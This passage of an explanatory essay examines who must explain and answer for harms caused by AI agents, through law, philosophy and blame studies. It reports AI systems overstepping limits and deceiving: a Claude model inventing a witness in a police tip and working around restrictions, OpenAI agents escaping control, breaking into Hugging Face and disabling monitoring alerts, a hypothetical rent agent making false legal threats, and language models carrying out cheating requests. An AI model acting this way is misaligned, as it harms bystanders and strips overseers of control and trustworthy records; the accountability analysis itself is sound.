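Blame is appropriate only if the explanation is inadequate. Asking for an explanation first encourages people to speak candidly, as a blameless postmortem does, but careless people can still be blamed. If the head of the group never wrote an adequate agenda or never read the records, she is at fault in the ordinary way. If she did both and the system failed to follow the agenda, its provider owes the explanation.

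Baum and colleagues recognise that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A company could write a 40-page agenda and never read the agent's records. An outsider could test for this by asking what the last inspection changed. Baum and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent that needs this kind of oversight should not be deployed until technology can support it. Their account covers a single human principal, so a company that adopts it must first decide which member of staff has that role.

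### What an adequate explanation contains

People rarely give or expect a complete chain of causes. As Coeckelbergh notes, they select what the other person wants and needs to know, so a company should ask the people affected what they want explained. Someone harmed by an AI system will usually need five things:

| Part | Who holds it | In the rent case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The deployer, from its logs; sometimes the provider that hosts the model | The text of the letter, and the fact that no court had ordered anything |
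| Why the system did it, as far as anyone knows | Deployer and developer together | The results of the reruns |
| Why people deployed it | The managers who made the decision | The reason for letting an agent write to tenants without approval |
| What people knew beforehand | The developer, from its tests; the deployer, from trials and complaints | Any earlier false threats, and any change of model version |
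| What changes | Whoever has the power to make each change | New approval rules, and redress for the tenant |

The property company can't complete this list alone if the developer keeps its test results to itself. It should therefore secure access to them by contract before it puts the agent to work. If the reruns had come out as in the last column of the rerun table, the company might write:

> Our AI agent falsely told you that bailiffs were coming. No court had ordered it. When we reran your case 100 times, the agent made a false threat 62 times. When we removed its target for reducing arrears, it did so only 11 times, so the target was probably a main cause. Leaving out your hospital stay made no detectable difference, but we don't know whether the agent considered it. We let the agent send letters without approval to save staff time. We had tested an earlier version, which made far fewer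 threats, but we did not repeat the tests after an update. A member of staff now approves every letter that mentions legal action. We will repay what your loan cost you.

In the letter, the company admits what it doesn't know and gives the tenant several points to challenge, whereas "Our system experienced an error" would give her none.

### Duties in law and publishing

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to parts of such an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

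The Act sets 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The European Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules does not list this article, but it covers the section that defines which systems are high-risk. The right to an explanation may therefore have little practical effect until that definition applies.

In 2019 Coeckelbergh described the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as giving people only a right to information, and called for a right to explanation. The EU Court of Justice largely recognised such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data.

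The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The rerun test produces this kind of comparison when it removes the hospital note from the tenant's file. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. If the company doing the assessment claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

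The moral duty to explain is wider than these two legal rights, neither of which clearly covers the rent letter. The rent agent may not count as high-risk, and the GDPR right concerns fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A court might not regard a threatening email as a decision. Even where the rights apply, they don't expressly require a company to disclose what it knew beforehand or what it will change.

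Academic journals have adopted a rule that people must answer for published work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises against listing chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics takes a similar position and holds human authors fully responsible for whatever an AI tool contributed. A researcher must therefore answer for a false reference that a model wrote in her paper.

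The rule makes sense even if models can give some reasons for what they write. Readers may find an error years later, when the instance that made it has stopped running and the developer may have withdrawn the model. An author has to remain available to investigate and correct the paper.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect.

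The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Two days later, Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

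The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The company took 72 days to notice the tip and another 9 to notify the police. Most of the delay came from the failure to notice, so faster notification would have helped only a little. If the tip had reached a detective in July, he could have spent weeks looking for a suspect who did not exist, or questioned an innocent person.

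| Part of the explanation | What Anthropic disclosed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The model's task, its instructions and the wording of the tip | Good, though the police supplied the name of the site |
| Why the model did it | Most of the reported cases show "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task | Weak for this case |
| Why people deployed it | The model was performing example tasks on random pages | Partial, because this describes the test without showing why it needed live forms |
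| What people knew beforehand | Earlier break-ins by Claude models during tests, and a large search for similar cases | Leaves an important question open |
| What changes | No live internet access in internal evaluations until monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and changes to training | Good, though Anthropic decides when its monitoring is reliable enough |

Persistence is a poor explanation of the false tip because the model met no obstacle to submitting the form. Its instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and any destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. Either the false murder tip counts as destructive and the model broke its instructions, or the instructions had a gap. According to Baum and colleagues' account, the provider would have to answer for the model's failure to comply, and the principal for the gap. Anthropic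 was both provider and principal, so it has to answer either way, as well as for the 72 days in which nobody there noticed what the model had done.

The question about earlier knowledge concerns a search that Anthropic described on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found nothing as severe as four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about. The false tip came to light 19 days later. An adequate explanation would establish whether the search covered that transcript and, if so, whether the reviewing model missed the tip or considered it less serious. Anthropic ranks the October cases well below the break-ins in severity, so its September statement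 could be accurate whichever of these happened.

Anthropic published its explanation in a report, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Police officials also met its representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The police spoke of "real victims, grieving families", but Fortune's account does not mention anyone contacting the victim's relatives. The relatives could hardly have recognised the case from Anthropic's report, which left out the organisations' names, partly at the organisations' request. But the police identified the site when they alerted the public, as O'Mara (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*.

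It is doubtful whether Kiener's test gives the relatives a claim, because the tip never reached an investigator and may not have harmed them. Coeckelbergh's argument covers them more easily, since he includes people an act could have affected. The police already have a reason to contact the family and may be the best people to tell them, but would need Anthropic's help to explain why the model invented a witness.

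## Dividing blame among developer, deployer and user

A manager can owe the tenant an answer about the rent letter without deserving blame for it. To decide who is to blame, the complaint handler has to compare the developer, the property company that deployed the agent, and the user, who gives the agent its tasks. The user here might be an arrears clerk who uploaded a list of overdue accounts that morning. Each has an excuse. The developer never asked for threats, the company's managers never saw the letter, and the clerk only supplied a list.

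### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, excuses like these can all be good at the same time. The argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine acts partly on rules that it acquired for itself.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict or control the particular act that does the harm.
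4. So neither deserves blame for that act.
5. The machine can't bear the blame either, so nobody can.

Matthias wrote mainly about the people. The step about the machine comes from Oimann and Tollon's later restatement in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*.

We divide blame for harm caused by an ordinary machine according to its operating manual, which transfers control to the operator by explaining what the machine will do. Even a candle, which has no written manual, comes with an understanding of how it should behave. If a lit candle burns the house down, we blame whoever lit it, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

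Matthias thinks learning upsets this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The wait also isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the responsibility gap.

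Sparrow came to a stricter conclusion about weapons. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If its programmers warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, whoever sent it into battle accepted the risk. Even without a warning, Sparrow thinks the programmers become less responsible as the machine becomes more autonomous, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for stray shells, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible in the same way once the machine really chooses its own targets. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

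### Weak points in the argument

The comparison with parents doesn't support Sparrow's conclusion. Parents stop being responsible for a grown child because the child can now bear responsibility, and Sparrow denies that the machine can. A dog is a closer comparison. Its behaviour is also hard to predict, but an owner who leaves it alone with a baby is still responsible for any harm it does.

The third step concerns a particular act, but blame usually requires only that someone could have foreseen that *kind* of harm. The managers at the property company could have predicted that an agent with a target for collecting money might write something false to get it, even though nobody there could have predicted this email to this tenant. Matthias allows in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, and calls this a different point, but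 it is the most important one for dividing blame.

His lift also kept learning in the building, whereas the rent model's weights stayed the same after release. Its developer could therefore have tested exactly what it sold, though testers can only sample a model's behaviour. There could still be a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, or if everybody took reasonable precautions and harm happened anyway.

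### When everyone was careful

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) includes a case in which a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. The robots adapt to the residents' preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The developers had worked with physical therapists to make the robot safe.

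Porter argues that the harm is still attributable to the people who delegated the lifting, including whoever delegated it on the spot and those who earlier designed the robot and approved it for this purpose. They later lost control and foresight only because they had decided to hand over the task. Delegation is therefore an exception to the requirement that people have control and foresight.

Porter uses "attributable" to mean that the harm gives us a basis for judging these people morally, though the judgement may be favourable. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they considered only how likely and severe the harm was and left out moral values, or if their purpose did not justify the risk. The care home's purpose was to help residents and spare its staff exhausting work. The property company let its agent send letters without approval to save staff time, which is a much weaker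 reason to expose tenants to false threats. So the company could deserve blame even if it had tested the agent carefully. But the letter shows at most that managers were willing to put tenants at risk, not that any of them is deceitful.

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Tigard reasons that if we can trace responsibility to humans, nothing is missing. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then the demand for a culprit was a mistake. One of Matthias's own examples supports this. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with poor visibility and a 20-minute signal delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost.

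But the tenant, rather than society, paid for the agent's mistake, while the property company gained from using the agent. Danaher reports that a European Commission study of autonomous vehicles distinguished several gaps that can follow a harm, including having nobody to blame, nobody to explain it and nobody to pay for it. If the letter was a fluke and the company had taken every reasonable precaution, it could be right that nobody is to blame, but someone should still repay the tenant's loan.

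Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where every option sacrifices something that matters and leaves a moral stain. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, faces such a choice. She can tell herself that it isn't really tragic, make it and live with the burden, or pass the choice and its burden to a colleague. A machine could make the choice without anyone bearing that burden. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worth a gap in responsibility. Even then, somebody at the hospital has to choose the machine and approve its priorities, so part of the burden may only shift to that person. The argument doesn't help the property company, because the tenant's case wasn't tragic. The agent could have offered her a payment plan without lying to anybody.

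### Questions about control and foresight

The complaint handler can judge control and foresight more easily by asking what each party could have known, tested, limited or stopped.

| Party | Known | Tested | Limited | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Had its own tests or other customers' complaints revealed false threats? | Did it repeat its tests on the updated model? | Could it have trained the tendency away, or warned deployers? | Could it have withdrawn the version once reports came in? |
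| Deployer | Had other tenants complained? Did anyone read the developer's warnings? | Did it try the current version on old cases? | Could it have softened the target or required approval for some letters? | Could anyone pause the agent, and how fast? |
| User | Did the clerk know that the agent sometimes invents legal action? | Did the clerk have the time and the means to check its claims? | Could the clerk have left out tenants with a note of illness? | Did the clerk see the letter before it went out? |

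A party is to blame only if it could reasonably have done something and had no good excuse for not doing it. A clerk who never saw the letters and could not pause the agent had very little control, although employees in that position often get the blame. A warning can move blame from developer to deployer, as Sparrow suggests, but only if it is specific enough to act on. The company would not have known from "Outputs may be inaccurate" that it should check for invented court orders.

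The rerun test helps to show where to look first:

| Result of the reruns | Where to look first | What could shift the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Chance output: 2 threats in 100 | The company, which sent letters in bulk without checks | Evidence that the developer knew the rate and concealed it |
| Instruction followed: removing the line about bailiffs cuts threats from 94 to 4 | Whoever at the company wrote or kept the line | A promise by the developer that the model refuses to make false legal threats |
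| Misleading input: correcting the court record cuts threats from 90 to 3 | Whoever entered the record or should have checked it | Software that made it easy to open the wrong tenant's file |
| Model's own tendency: 62 threats, but 11 without the target and 9 with the previous version | The developer for the update, and the company for the target and for not repeating its tests | A clear warning from the developer that the company ignored |

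### Why shares of blame don't add up to 100 per cent

In the last row, removing the target prevents 82 per cent of the threats, and going back to the previous version prevents 85 per cent. These figures add up to far more than 100 per cent because most of the threats depended on both the target and the update. They therefore can't be read as shares of the blame for the company, which chose the target, and the developer, which released the update.

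Kiener, who thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, discusses cases like the following. Carol designs a vehicle's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

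Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole crash, since no part of it belongs to only one of them. Kiener takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman the point that someone can be fully responsible for something without being solely responsible for it.

Blame is hard to divide in proportion to causal contribution. Kiener accepts that contributions can affect the degree of responsibility, but shows how hard they are to measure. In one case, two assassins each fire a bullet that is enough to kill. In another, the two bullets kill only in combination. Each assassin contributes less in the second case if causing something means transferring energy to it, but more if it means making a difference to whether it happens, because either could have prevented the death by not firing. A complaint handler who wrote "developer 40 per cent, company 60 per cent" would be claiming more precision than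 the facts support. Courts sometimes need such figures anyway, to divide compensation.

### Three legal routes

| Route | What the injured person must show | Whom it mainly reaches | Difficulty in the rent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused foreseeable harm | Any of the three parties | She needs evidence of what each one knew |
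| Strict product liability | A defective product caused the harm, whether or not anyone was careless | The developer, and anyone who substantially altered the product | Her loss is purely financial |
| Liability for an agent's acts | The agent did wrong while doing the company's business | The deployer | Software is not legally an employee |

#### Negligence

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test for carelessness. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

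B < P × L.

Suppose the property company sends 10,000 letters a year, 2 per cent of them contain a false threat, and one in ten of the tenants who receive a threat loses £800. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × £800, or £16,000 a year. Paying staff £2 a letter to read all of them would cost £20,000, but reading only the 500 that mention legal action would cost £1,000 and catch nearly all the threats. Even a company whose agent rarely makes false threats could therefore be negligent if it didn't read those 500, provided it knew or should have known roughly how often the threats occurred. The calculation leaves out the tenants' fear, so it understates the case for checking.

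California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in such claims that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the part of Matthias's argument about control but leaves the part about foresight. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that they didn't cause it, or that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so a tenant in California would still have to prove negligence or find another ground for her claim.

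#### Strict product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If several businesses are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and they settle their shares among themselves.

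The directive addresses Matthias's lift example almost directly. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Foresight still matters, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence.

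Courts can also order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. These rules help claimants who can't see a developer's test results.

But the directive covers individuals only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not have covered the business database that the Replit agent deleted. Even if the tenant lived in the EU, it would not cover the interest on her loan unless the threat had also made her ill. It is also aimed at those who make and supply products, so it doesn't apply to a company that only uses one.

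#### Liability for an agent's acts

Employers usually have to pay for wrongs their employees commit on the job, even if the employer was careful. A chatbot is not legally an employee, and Air Canada tried to use this to avoid liability in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt to book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care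 to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal decides small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. It held the airline liable for its own negligent misrepresentation, not for a wrong by the chatbot. The ruling is still useful to the tenant, who also lost money by relying on information from a company's software. Her easiest claim is therefore against the property company, while the developer is harder to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds that important gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for model developers.

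### A proposal from animal law

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose classing AI systems roughly as medieval English law classed animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their "canine agentic framework", which classes systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

| Risk | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
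|---|---|---|
| Low | **Pomeranian**: a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people. | **Fox**: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. Society mostly tolerates it. |
| High | **Pit bull**: an AI that drives a vehicle or prioritises emergency patients. The owner faces closer regulation. | **Wolf**: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents. Medieval communities killed wolves. |

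Farrar's article compares MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to advise businesses, to a Pomeranian. The chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city was still the chatbot's owner.

The framework is useful for deciding how strictly to regulate a system before anything goes wrong. It is less useful for dividing blame afterwards, because a dog usually has one owner, while an AI model has a developer, a deployer and a user. Farrar presents the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but by the framework's own test they were closer to escaped pit bulls, because everyone knew which company had trained and run them.

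Another idea from older animal law fits AI agents well. Under English common law, the keeper of a normally harmless animal was strictly liable for an attack only if he already knew that this particular animal was dangerous. By analogy, the property company would have a better excuse for the first false threat than for any that followed a complaint.

### The arithmetic of Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to quantify how much blame a developer and a user each bore for a fatal crash. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her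 boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that compensation before this split was $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total compensation | $59m + $70m | $129m |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129m | $86.43m |
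| Tesla's share | 33% of $129m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Set by the jury | $200m |
| Total that Tesla must pay | $42.57m + $200m | $242.57m |

Tesla therefore bore a third of the responsibility but owed about 74 per cent of the total damages, because the punitive damages fell on it alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. If Tesla had been liable for the full compensation, as businesses can be under the EU directive, it could have owed up to $329 million, less an adjustment for the settlement. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

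McGee could have stopped the car if he had been watching the road, and he admitted his responsibility from the start. The jury still found that his carelessness did not clear Tesla. Tesla maintained that Autopilot was never a substitute for an attentive driver, but Hanson Bridgett notes that the company made bold claims when describing the features. A developer that encourages people to trust a system has more reason to foresee that they will stop paying attention. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla should take the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries.

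The Lincoln Daily News article *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who recovered crash data Tesla had repeatedly denied having. People who can't afford such an expert might never learn what a developer knew.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, and no ruling was known as of early December. In a 9 July brief, the Chamber and its allies argued that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

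Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, supported by Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If "compensation" means Tesla's own share, the cap would be $127.71 million and Tesla would owe $170.28 million in total. If it means the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and would not lower the award.

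### California's suit against OpenAI

Uthmeier has been tougher on OpenAI, which he sued in June 2026 for allegedly releasing a product it knew could harm people. California then sued the company on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the agents involved, so that case doesn't require dividing blame among the three. It depends largely on what OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented.

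*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and of being a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The alleged signs presumably include the June alert. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

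The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. It says company officials told Bonta's office that they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. The state says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is true, outsiders can't check whether the earlier incidents resembled the July attack, so they lack the best evidence of whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

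Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from them, restore money that people and organisations lost, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people a false statement reached, which could make the total far higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models might matter more than either sum.

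OpenAI replies that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. It cites its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That last point may help its complaint of unequal treatment, but it weakens any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, because it suggests OpenAI also knew that agents could behave this way.

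The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, whether OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, or whether testing a model can be a public nuisance. AB 316 may prevent OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, though the company's public statement doesn't rely on that argument. OpenAI can still argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen an attack on another company, even if it knew that agents sometimes escaped.

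## Checking that blame has not fallen on the wrong party

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing in court that an AI acted on its own, but a company can still offer that excuse to a customer, a newspaper or its own staff. If they accept it, they blame the model, and nobody asks about the people who trained, released and instructed it. People may also wrongly blame whichever employee was most directly involved, such as the arrears clerk.

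### How readily people blame an AI

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early doses of a Covid vaccine to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were working on the front lines. Its leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", though people had chosen what the algorithm should count. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) opens with this episode and tests whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind, and whether they blame the humans around it less.

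In Joo's first study, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. The AI got less than 8 per cent on average. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

That was only a correlation, so Joo next varied how the story described the AI. Some participants read about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. Others read about a nameless program that did the same thing in the story.

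| Joo's experiment | How people assigned blame | Blame on the AI, with and without an apparent mind | Blame on the company, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, 163 people | A separate rating for each party, from 1 to 7 | 3.0 and 2.4 | 6.0 and 5.6 |
| Third study, 101 people | Shares that had to total 100% | 10.2% and 5.8% | 23.2% and 29.5% |

Both times, people blamed the AI more when it seemed to have a mind. They blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed total, so that more blame for one party meant less for another. When they could blame everyone as much as they liked, they blamed the company slightly more, though chance could explain the difference. The drop in the third study was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and reached the usual threshold for significance only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one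 direction. The evidence that a humanlike AI reduces blame on the company is therefore weak, and Joo didn't ask about users.

People can assign some responsibility to an AI even when it has no personal details, such as a name. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that people divided responsibility between a driver and a car's warning system when the system used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both systems as mere tools.

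### Whether people hide behind an AI

A user who has done something wrong with an AI's help has a motive to blame the AI. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, looked for this bias in three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In one story, either the participant or a stranger called Alex chose the "Assertive" driving mode in a self-driving Tesla, which then hit a pedestrian. Participants judged their own conduct slightly less harshly than Alex's, at −32.6 against −36.0 on a scale from −50 to 50. They also credited the car with slightly more agency when they imagined owning it, at 3.9 out of 7 against 3.5. Dong and Bocian treat the agency rating as a stand-in for responsibility.

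In another story, someone consults an AI adviser on ethics, then keeps $8 of $10 and gives a stranger $2. When the adviser had approved of the split, participants judged themselves less harshly (−11.6) than another person (−20.8). When it had called the split unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2) than the other person (−12.9). They seem to have used the AI's approval as an excuse.

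Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that working with an AI can increase the blame on a human. In four studies (302, 602, 296 and 601 participants), people read that a two-member team at a lender had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. They then divided responsibility between a human and a partner, which was either an AI or another human. They assigned the human 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI, with small to fairly large effect sizes (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). One reason seems to be that participants thought the AI had less autonomy.

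The fourth study helps to reconcile the two sets of results, because it varied both the partner and the person judged:

| Person judged | Responsibility with an AI partner | Responsibility with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

People judged themselves 8 to 10 points more leniently whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the AI didn't make them more self-serving. Having an AI partner made them assign more responsibility to the human, even when that human was themselves. Dong and Bocian's adviser differed in having endorsed the selfish choice. A complaint handler should therefore be most careful with the excuse "the system recommended it". All these participants judged imaginary events, and people with a job to lose might shift more blame.

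### Cheating through vague instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do. In the first two, 597 and 801 participants each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple program.

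| Method of reporting | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing a rule, a participant has to spell out the lie, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, she can ask for profit and let the machine misreport the roll. The 15 per cent honesty rate partly reflects the design, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a participant choosing at random would have picked it about 14 per cent of the time. But the main result held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

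An arrears target resembles the dial, because a manager can set one without writing "frighten people". The manager may not have thought about how the agent would meet the target. The complaint handler should therefore ask for the targets and settings as well as the written instructions, and ask what the manager expected the agent to do when a tenant couldn't pay.

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own classification, with no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Across this task and a similar one about evading tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying, while language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The most effective remedy was an explicit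 ban on the particular lie, added at the end of the user's instructions.

Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all old now, so the compliance rates may not apply to current models. The human results are less likely to become outdated. An employee who refuses to lie is a check on her employer. If the company replaces her with an obedient AI agent, it removes that check, and it would be perverse for the agent to take the blame as well.

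### The Grok apology

On 28 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated and shared a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Three days later it posted on the social network X that it "deeply" regretted the incident, admitted "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". When someone else requested "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should log off.

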